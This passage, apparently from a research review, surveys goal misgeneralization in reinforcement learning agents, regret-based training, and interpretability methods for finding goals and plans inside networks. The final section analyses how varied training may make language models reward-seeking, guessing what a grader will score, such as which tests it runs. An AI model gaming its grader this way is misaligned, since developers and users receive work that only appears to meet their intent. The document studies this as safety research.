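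In another game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with one. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displays the keys it already had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that they can achieve more often.

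One agent can also contain two different proxies. The training method, PPO, trains an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. In 950 CoinRun images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. An auditor who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall, and would have wrongly expected the agent to stop there.

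### Training on the levels with the most regret

Developers who suspect a particular proxy can add levels that penalize it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a training method that looks for such levels without knowing the proxy. It relies on the agent's regret in each level, its shortfall from the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret of more than $C$ under the true goal in that level. In the model, a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing. The rest are non-distinguishing, so pursuing the proxy in them loses no reward under the true goal.

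Ordinary training maximizes average reward over the training levels. Rare distinguishing levels barely affect that average, so if training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at a policy that always pursues the proxy. After deployment, that policy can fall more than $\beta C$ short. For example, with $\alpha = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, the policy loses at most 0.001 in training, which is within the tolerance, but can lose more than 0.5 in deployment.

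The alternative is to minimize the agent's regret in the worst level:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta).$$

If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has a worst-case regret of zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore on average over any mix of levels in deployment. The rarity of the distinguishing levels doesn't matter, because the adversary that picks the worst level can always pick one of them. In the example, the proxy policy has a regret of more than 0.5 in those levels, while the tolerance is 0.01.

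The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. If two levels look identical but require opposite turns, every policy has some regret in at least one of them. The agent may then have little incentive to improve in levels where its regret is already below that unavoidable amount.

It also matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized reward in a maze game. For most training mixes, walls cut off the cheese in about 80% of the levels it chose, and the agents learned little.

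The method also requires the true reward to be available in the distinguishing levels. This is easy in a maze, where the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. But in Friedl and colleagues' example, a human engineer grades code and misses subtle bugs, so an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict earns the full reward. Its measured regret is zero, so the adversary has no incentive to choose these cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such rare situations.

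### How rare distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three games on 13×13 grids. In the first, cheese usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, and reaching the dish is the proxy goal. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

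With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized in the corner game and in keys and chests until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

Each training cycle used 256 levels for 128 steps each, so a run of 200 million steps in the corner game covered about 1.6 million levels. When 1% of the levels had the cheese placed at random, the agents met about 16,000 such levels and still learned to go to the corner. The theorems on inferring rewards consider how many environments differ and in what way, but the outcome of training also depends on how often the agent meets them.

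The regret-based methods keep a buffer of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on those. One method only collects levels from the ordinary generator. Another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies, for instance by moving a wall. The researchers estimated regret either by comparing the agent's current reward with the highest it had ever earned in that level, or by computing the best possible reward exactly. In the corner game, every regret-based method prevented misgeneralization at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

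The practical methods fell short of the theorem in several ways:

- Without exact regret, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. Agents rarely opened many chests in the distinguishing levels by chance, so the highest reward on record was a poor guide to what was possible.
- The less advanced methods also misgeneralized when distinguishing levels were very rare, because the adversary can't replay a level that it has never found.
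- With no distinguishing levels at all, the methods failed unless the edits could create some. ACCEL succeeded even then when its edits could move the cheese, but someone had to provide an edit that varied the right feature.
- Some agents had blind spots. The researchers put the cheese in 122 different places in one maze, and found agents that did well overall but failed at particular places. An auditor who tried only a few positions could miss these failures.

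Ordinary training improved a little when it ran longer. In the dish game with a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than those trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers an explanation of why more training would help. Its theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian learner that trades regret against complexity. With little experience, this learner may favor a simple policy with higher regret over a complex one with lower regret. The theory predicts that it moves to the complex policy in sudden steps as it gains experience. If "go to the dish" is the simpler policy for a network, rare distinguishing levels would take a long time to outweigh that advantage.

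### When training doesn't settle the goal

The dish game also shows how much the goal an agent learns can depend on the agent itself. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, one for each kind of object, but the researchers deliberately gave the dish six identical grids and the cheese only one. When they gave the dish a single grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares of distinguishing levels. Adding grids made the agent much more prone to misgeneralize. These changes affected only how the agent perceived the maze, while the goals and the mix of levels stayed the same.

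If no training level distinguishes two goals, only the learner's biases and chance can determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in mazes, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, for a less obvious reason than a preference for color over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the test was flawed because shrinking the image to the 64×64 pixels the agent sees made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They then redrew the objects in pure colors, used 5×5 mazes without dead ends, and shortened a training run from 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

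In one experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line, with only the random seed differing between them, and each was tested on 1,000 levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Almost all the agents still navigated well.

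The explanation is that the agent receives separate red, green and blue images, and a yellow line appears in both the red and the green one, so an agent can learn to find it in either. An agent that relies on the red image has trouble seeing a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem, and its goal seems to depend on color. An agent that relies on the green image sees both objects and tends to choose the line, so its goal seems to depend on shape. Training never favored either image for finding the line, although textured backgrounds may have made one more useful.

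To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Their choice between the lines explained 56% of the variance in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

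Some preferences were rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a preference occurs once in 512 runs, a developer who retrained an agent 100 times would have an 82% chance of never seeing it. Langosco and colleagues' ten consistent seeds are therefore evidence of what agents usually learn, but they don't rule out rare exceptions. A seed in these experiments fixes both the initial network and the sequence of levels, so the results don't show which of the two made the agents differ.

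These agents fit Friedl and colleagues' lemma that training may produce any of the goals its environments fail to distinguish. "Reach a line", "reach something yellow" and "reach something bright in the green image" all earned the full reward, and agents trained with different seeds favored different ones. Adding levels with a yellow gem and a red line, and rewarding only the line, would penalize the last two goals. But "reach anything that isn't a gem" would still earn the full reward, and whether an agent learned that goal would again depend on its biases.

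### Predicting goals from the training history

If the learner's biases are regular, one could predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with 298 agents, trained in 190 distinct pipelines by their count. Each pipeline had one or two stages of 3 million steps. In each stage, the agent navigated random 8×8 mazes to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, sometimes with a second, worthless object present. They then tested each agent on every pair from 24 objects, whose features included one color and two shapes that had never been goals. This gave 276 test environments, with 100 episodes in each.

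The agents' choices were largely consistent, even though nothing in their training determined which object they should choose in most of these pairs. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for each object to the agent's choices on three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict its choices on the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores predicted the preferred object correctly 89.73% of the time. This is a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, since the scores act as a reward function. The accuracy measures how well an agent's choices on some pairs predict its choices on others, not how well its training predicts them.

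Shape generally influenced the agents more than color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the color of the walls, had the least influence. The earlier maze agents had seemed to prefer color. Whether shape or color has more influence depends on the network, the images and the particular shapes and colors.

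Goals from the first stage often persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent trained first on another red object learned to value crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses. Agents trained on goals with more distinct features also pursued more kinds of object. Variety across stages can therefore add goals as well as rule them out, and an auditor who knows only the last stage may not think to test for goals from earlier stages.

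### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model that simulates how an agent's preferences change during training. It works as follows:

1. A vector $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones describes each object's color and shape.
2. Ten latent variables $w$ describe the agent's current preferences. A matrix $S$, the same for all agents, converts them into values for the ten features. The value of an object is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, the sum of the values of its color and its shape.
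3. The agent reaches an object with probability proportional to $e^v$, and reaches nothing with probability proportional to 1.
4. In each stage, the model adjusts $w$ in small steps to raise the probability $P$ of reaching the goal, plus an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$. Without a second object in the maze, each step is proportional to

$$(1-\tau v)\,P(1-P)\,S^\top\phi.$$

5. The next stage starts from the final $w$ of the previous one.

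An outer loop then adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ until the simulated choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. That makes 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents.

Each step changes $w$ only until $v$ reaches $1/\tau$. With the fitted $\tau$ of about 0.7, a fully trained simulated agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time. How the change in $w$ is divided between color and shape depends on $S$.

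A simplified case shows how this produces the observed patterns. Suppose learning stops at a value of 1.2, all features start at zero, and crosses gain value twice as fast as red or diamonds.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

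In the second row, the agent's first stage gives 0.6 each to red and diamond. A red cross is then worth 0.6, so the second stage adds only the missing 0.6, with 0.2 going to red and 0.4 to cross. The second stage doesn't change the value of diamond. Reversing the order doubles the value of a cross. If the goals shared no feature, the order would make no difference here, and Brown and Young found no strong order effects in such cases.

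They measured the gap between predicted and observed choice frequencies (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower is better) for this model and several rivals:

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Only the last stage counts | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| All stages count, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
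| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |

No model that adds separate values for color and shape could score below 0.125 on all agents, even with values fitted to each agent's choices. The latent model therefore achieves about 89% of the possible improvement over guessing, using only the training history. When Brown and Young fitted it to three quarters of the pipelines and tested it on the rest, it scored nearly the same, 0.153. It predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Part of the remaining error may be due to chance, since each agent had a single seed and the yellow-line agents varied considerably between seeds.

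### Whether the fitted latents are identified

The ten latents predict choices well, but the choices don't determine them uniquely, because rotating the latents, and rotating $S$ and the starting point to match, changes no prediction. This is the same ambiguity as in the Gaussian example of causal representation learning. Brown and Young deal with it by requiring $S$ to be upper-triangular, with zeros below the diagonal. That selects one version by convention, so no single latent has a meaning of its own.

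They instead interpret the product $SS^\top$, which rotation leaves unchanged. Its diagonal entries are supposed to measure how strongly each feature drives generalization, and they are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. But these numbers aren't identified either. Every object has exactly one color and one shape, so adding 1 to the value of every color and subtracting 1 from the value of every shape changes no object's value. Similarly, adding any row of ten numbers to each color row of $S$ and subtracting it from each shape row leaves every simulated choice the same throughout training. Yet with the right row of numbers, this change makes every color appear to drive generalization more strongly than every shape.

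The data can identify how training on one object changes the value of another. For example, after training on a red cross, an agent may choose a blue cross over a red ring, and any version of the model that fits the data must reproduce that choice. The finding that shape usually outweighs color is based on choices like this one, so it doesn't depend on the conventions behind $S$.

The evidence for the simulated learning process is weaker than the overall fit suggests. When fitted to all agents, the model that ignores the order of the stages does almost as well as the full model. The full model has a clearer advantage on the harder test of predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents. Eight latents fit as well as ten.

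An auditor could use such a model to choose which tests to run first, such as offering blue diamonds to an agent that once trained on them. But the auditor would need many similar agents to fit the model, and Brown and Young tried only one type of network, one training method and one kind of maze. They also didn't look for the latents in each network's 4.8 million parameters. A network could make the same choices by storing a separate detector for each object it has trained on, with nothing resembling the ten latents.

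## Experiments on finding goals inside trained networks

Brown and Young predicted their agents' choices without examining the agents' networks. Other researchers have looked for goals and plans in a network's activations, then changed those activations to see how the agent's behavior changed. How much an auditor can learn from a network's activations seems to depend partly on how varied its training was.

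### The diversity hypothesis

In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained a network on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and looked for features, which are patterns of activation that respond to something in particular. They compressed the activations in one layer into a few features and calculated how much each one raised or lowered the network's estimate of its future reward. Many responded to recognizable objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. The other layers were much harder to interpret.

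The readable layer dealt with objects and their locations, which CoinRun's level generator also varies. The game's basic visual patterns and rules hardly vary. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis. It holds that a network usually develops interpretable features for one layer of description, such as objects or basic visual patterns, if its training varied enough in that respect, and only then. With too little variety, a network can memorize its levels, so training does not favor general features. They meant the "if" loosely, because a feature must also matter for the task.

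To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers, who were not told the number of levels, then judged eight features of each agent. They asked whether the feature focused consistently on the same objects and whether its effect on the reward estimate made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
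|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. As the number of training levels increased from 1,000 to 30,000, interpretability rose along with success on new levels. Below 1,000, adding training levels improved success on new levels but not interpretability. The ratings were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could partly guess the number of training levels from the agents' reward estimates, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

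They had firmer evidence that the original network used its features. They edited its weights by hand to blind it to buzzsaws and tested it on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the unedited network hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited one must have had some other way of detecting them.

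Later studies of maze and Sokoban agents found readable variables in networks trained on many generated levels. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because the studies didn't compare these networks with ones trained on only a few levels. In an early attempt to extend the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues retrained their network with randomly generated graphics, but its visual features didn't become noticeably easier to display. They suggest that variety may only help if the task requires the agent to deal with it.

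Even if the hypothesis is true, understanding what a feature responds to doesn't by itself identify the network's goal. The coin was at the end of every level here too, so a network could have a readable coin feature and a readable wall feature without anyone knowing which it pursued. The network's estimate of its chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98%, apparently because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. But the shape was next to a wall, so this doesn't clearly show which of the two it pursued.

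### Predicting a variable and using it

Researchers often look for a variable with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the variable from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one activation records the coin's position, another records the wall's, and the agent moves toward whatever position the second one holds. A probe can predict the coin's position perfectly from the first activation, even though changing that activation has no effect on the agent's behavior.

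A probe can also track the wrong variable. If researchers train a probe to predict the coin's position on ordinary CoinRun levels, it may learn to read the wall's position instead, since the coin is always next to the wall. Testing the probe on levels with the coin elsewhere would reveal this error, but it wouldn't show whether the agent uses the coin's position.

Levine describes activation patching, which can show whether a variable inside the network affects the agent's behavior. The researcher overwrites part of an activation with its value on a different input and measures whether the behavior changes. In the example, patching the second activation would change where the agent goes, but patching the first would not. A variable that affects behavior still need not be part of the goal. For example, buzzsaws affect the agent's moves because it avoids them.

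### Redirecting the maze agent

Mini and colleagues used interventions to study the maze agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The agent had trained on 100,000 generated mazes with different walls, but the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 region at the top right.

They found the eleven cheese-tracking channels by eye, among 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

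A second test was less favorable to the idea that the channels carry only the cheese's position. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's position in the other maze was random, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same position in both mazes. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried nothing else, but it was higher than the 0.60% that the same procedure produced in eleven randomly chosen channels.

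To redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and raised one activation at the target location. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path there. This was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.647 completes a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time, though it may still arrive by a detour. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find.

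Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, also weakened the agent's pursuit of the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. So changing the amount of each vector does not simply raise or lower how strongly the agent pursues the corresponding target.

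The channels also don't show which goal the agent will pursue in a given maze. Mini and colleagues predicted this from three distances in the maze with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Even after they accounted for the number of steps to the cheese, the agent was more likely to go for it when it was close in a straight line, although an optimal agent would consider only the steps.

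### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planning method. Its network has a memory and repeats its computation three times before each move. They trained it for 250 million steps on a large set of levels, each with four boxes and four targets.

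They then trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe was given only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, but did far better than probes given the board itself. Put together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before moving.

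For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The probes provided a direction in activation space for each prediction. The researchers added the direction for "never" along the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. They counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route, and compared this with adding random directions of similar size:

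| Which route they changed | Probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Each kind of test used 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they give weaker evidence than 200 separate designs would.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) found that a similar network represents a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) showed that individual channels in this network store the plan, so researchers can read it without probes. For example, a channel for "right" is active at squares from which a box will later move right. The researchers labeled 75 of the network's 96 channels, and 59 of those represented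 paths.

When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%. The team found the same kinds of channels in four more networks trained with different random seeds.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how often they could make the agent take a different move. For box movements, changing the channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and using an earlier probe succeeded in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases and the probe in 20.7%. They say the channels for the agent's movements scored lower because these channels influence the agent only when it isn't pushing a box. A variable can therefore predict what an agent will do but have little influence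 on it in many situations.

These variables represent plans rather than goals, so an auditor who can read them may learn where the agent is heading but not why. Bush and colleagues saw the agent extend its routes backward from the targets as well as forward from the boxes. If another feature had always appeared with the targets in training, an auditor could separate the two in a test level and see which one the backward routes start from.

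### Reading the goal from the policy itself

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree instead of a network to choose an agent's actions. This avoids having to search a network for variables. At each branch, the tree checks one fact about what the agent observes, such as whether lava is directly ahead.

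Marton and colleagues trained a decision tree on DistShift, a small grid in which the agent has to get past lava to a goal square. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task, but it had essentially learned to keep an empty square on the left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. Neither rule involves the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree checked for the goal and solved the changed levels.

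Neural networks failed in the same way, but their failure was not visible in advance. The tree was readable even though its training had no variety, so the diversity hypothesis applies at most to networks, which have to develop their own features. Marton and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization, although that term usually implies a competent agent, and an agent that gets stuck is no longer competent.

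Trees are also hard to scale up. On a spacecraft-landing task, the tree scored −57, while an ordinary network scored 241. An auditor could train a tree to imitate a finished network, but such trees often did much worse than the networks they copied. On DistShift they scored about the same as the network, though this doesn't show that the two would behave alike when the goal moves.

### Several explanations of one network

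An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first removed parts of the network and found 85 circuits, or subnetworks, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

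Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They tested those neurons with a form of activation patching. They recorded the neurons' values on one input, inserted them while the network processed another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, with a total of 159 possible placements in the network.

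Each of these explanations is a short logical formula and so is interpretable, but the tests don't identify one of them as correct. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training networks to compute more logic gates at once significantly reduced the average number of explanations per gate, up to four gates, with no clear further change up to six. This suggests that varied training can help with identifiability as well as interpretability, though the experiment varied the tasks, not the environments.

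The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, four formulas fit the same network, but two of them describe the same computation in the same two neurons and differ only in giving those neurons opposite labels, such as "not both" instead of "both". XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to tell explanations apart. Differences in placement are more serious, because one explanation may leave out a neuron that is essential to another.

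Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control the network may be enough. An auditor can accept several explanations that fit the evidence as long as they all predict the same behavior in the environments that matter. But two explanations of a CoinRun agent could predict the same behavior on every training level and different behavior once the coin moves.

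Another response is to set stricter requirements for an explanation. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Taufeeque and colleagues did something similar when they disrupted the 37 channels that don't represent paths. This caused a drop of 10.5%, so the path channels are not the whole explanation.

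Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the inputs for a fixed task leads to circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. If so, much of the ambiguity would be harmless. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. It found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

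### When a dictionary recovers the true directions

Researchers who study language models often describe activations in terms of directions instead of individual neurons or channels. If only a few features are active at a time, their directions need only be nearly perpendicular, so a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover these directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a "dictionary" of directions and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them, with a penalty on their total strength.

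According to Levine, classical theorems guarantee that the data determine the dictionary's directions, up to order and scale, if each activation combines only a few features and the combinations vary enough. Small amounts of noise do little harm. But real networks violate these conditions because their features tend to occur together, and researchers don't yet know when a sparse autoencoder recovers the true directions and when it merges them.

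Merging could happen in CoinRun, for example. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions of length 1 for the coin and the wall, and both are active with strength 1 whenever the end of the level is in view. A dictionary with both directions reconstructs the activation with a penalty of 2. A dictionary with a single direction halfway between them reconstructs it just as well with a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the autoencoder's training favors the merged direction.

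If the auditor adds levels with the coin elsewhere, the coin's direction also occurs alone, so the merged direction can no longer reconstruct every activation. The dictionary then needs separate directions for the coin and the wall. If it has room for a third direction, it can still lower the penalty by keeping the merged one for levels where the coin and the wall appear together. An auditor who found all three directions would have to intervene on them to learn which ones the agent uses.

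## How varied training can favor a different goal

Developers can train an agent on levels with the coin in unusual places, so that running right no longer earns the full reward. But new environments also change how much reward an agent earns by pursuing other goals, including some the developers never considered. An agent that works out what its grader will reward and does it can earn the full reward wherever the coin is.

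Varied training can favor reward-seeking, which means acting on what the model believes its grader will reward rather than on what users or developers want. This hardly applies to CoinRun agents, which have no concept of a grader. Language models do have one, and developers train them on many kinds of task, with programs or other models scoring the results. Suppose a model learns from one kind of coding task to check for empty lists, and from all its coding tasks that guessing which tests the grader will run raises its score. Adding a translation task won't reinforce checking for empty lists, but it may reinforce guessing what the grader will reward. Developers who add environments to remove narrow proxy goals may therefore strengthen reward-seeking, which is a broader proxy goal.

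### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, turns this argument into a mathematical model. It sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. Three quantities describe each environment:

- $p$, the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking
- $x$, the expected reward of a reward-seeking attempt
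- $y$, the expected reward of any other attempt

The difference $x - y$ is the skill gap. The average reward is $px + (1-p)y$, so training raises $p$ when the gap is positive. If $z = \log(p/(1-p))$ is the log-odds of reward-seeking, gradient ascent on the average reward gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha\,p(1-p)(x-y).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is there because a model that almost never reasons about its grader has few chances to discover that doing so pays.

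Meanwhile $x$ and $y$ rise with practice, each in proportion to how often the model makes that kind of attempt. The essay calls the speeds of these changes "learnabilities". Both kinds of attempt can eventually earn the full reward, so the model never needs reward-seeking to do well.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant in two ways. It may start with a higher expected reward and spread before the model gets better at the task by other means. Or it may start with the same expected reward but improve faster.

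When a model trains in several environments, what it learns in one partly transfers to the others, and more transfers if the environments are similar. This applies to the tendency to seek reward and to both skills. If the tendency transfers better than the ordinary skills, each added environment strengthens the tendency more than those skills.

A simplified case shows why a critical number of environments appears. Suppose reward-seeking attempts always succeed ($x = 1$), other attempts succeed half the time at first, and practice closes the gap $g = 1 - y$ at the rate $\beta(1-p)g$. Dividing this rate by the one for $z$ gives $dg/dz = -\beta/(\alpha p)$. Integrating from the starting probability $p_0$ up to $p = 1/2$ shows that reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts only if

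$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,g_0 > \frac{1}{p_0} - 2 + \log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

For $p_0 = 1\%$, the right side is about 103. The initial gap $g_0$ is 0.5, so $\alpha$ must be about 205 times $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, reward-seeking stays at about 1% in a single environment, because the model learns to do the task properly long before the tendency can spread.

Now suppose there are $N$ such environments, and that reward-seeking transfers fully between them while the ordinary skills don't transfer at all. Training in every environment then reinforces reward-seeking, which multiplies $\alpha$ by $N$ and leaves $\beta$ unchanged. Reward-seeking takes over at about 205 environments. If it starts at 0.1% of attempts, it needs about 2,010 environments, and at 0.01% about 20,000. The number needed grows roughly tenfold each time the starting rate falls tenfold. In the essay's own calculations,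 the critical number plotted against the starting probability is also nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

The result depends heavily on how well ordinary skills transfer. If 1% of what the model learns about one task carries over to each of the others, then $\beta$ grows with $N$ too, and the ratio of the two rates cannot exceed 100. The required ratio is 205, so no number of environments would be enough for a tendency that starts at 1%.

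The essay also simulates a less uniform version, in which environments are points in space, transfer is greater between nearby points, and starting skills, starting tendencies and learnabilities vary at random. The simulation uses three arrangements of the points, one of them in 100 dimensions. Reward-seeking still increased with the number of environments, provided it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than the ordinary skills.

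### Objections to the model

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. For instance, real reasoning doesn't divide cleanly into reward-seeking and everything else, and transfers between environments may not add up. The essay also assumes training on all environments in parallel, but says a curriculum of increasing difficulty would probably make little difference.

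A more doubtful assumption is that getting better at the task itself doesn't help a reward-seeker. A model that has guessed what the grader rewards still has to write the program. The essay notes that allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach, since reward-seeking attempts would benefit from all the practice. One commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that skills are hard to learn, and that if reward-seeking only works by drawing on the ordinary skill in each environment, there is no pressure to develop the extra reasoning as well. Which of them is right depends on how much knowing about the grader still helps once the model is good at the task, and it helps far more where the grader accepts shortcuts than where only good work passes.

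Another commenter, who thought the model was a good formalization overall, doubted that reward-seeking is especially easy to learn. Narrower drives quite plausibly make the best strategies easier to notice. An agent with a drive to write readable code might find better ways to do so than one that keeps reasoning about how its code will be scored.

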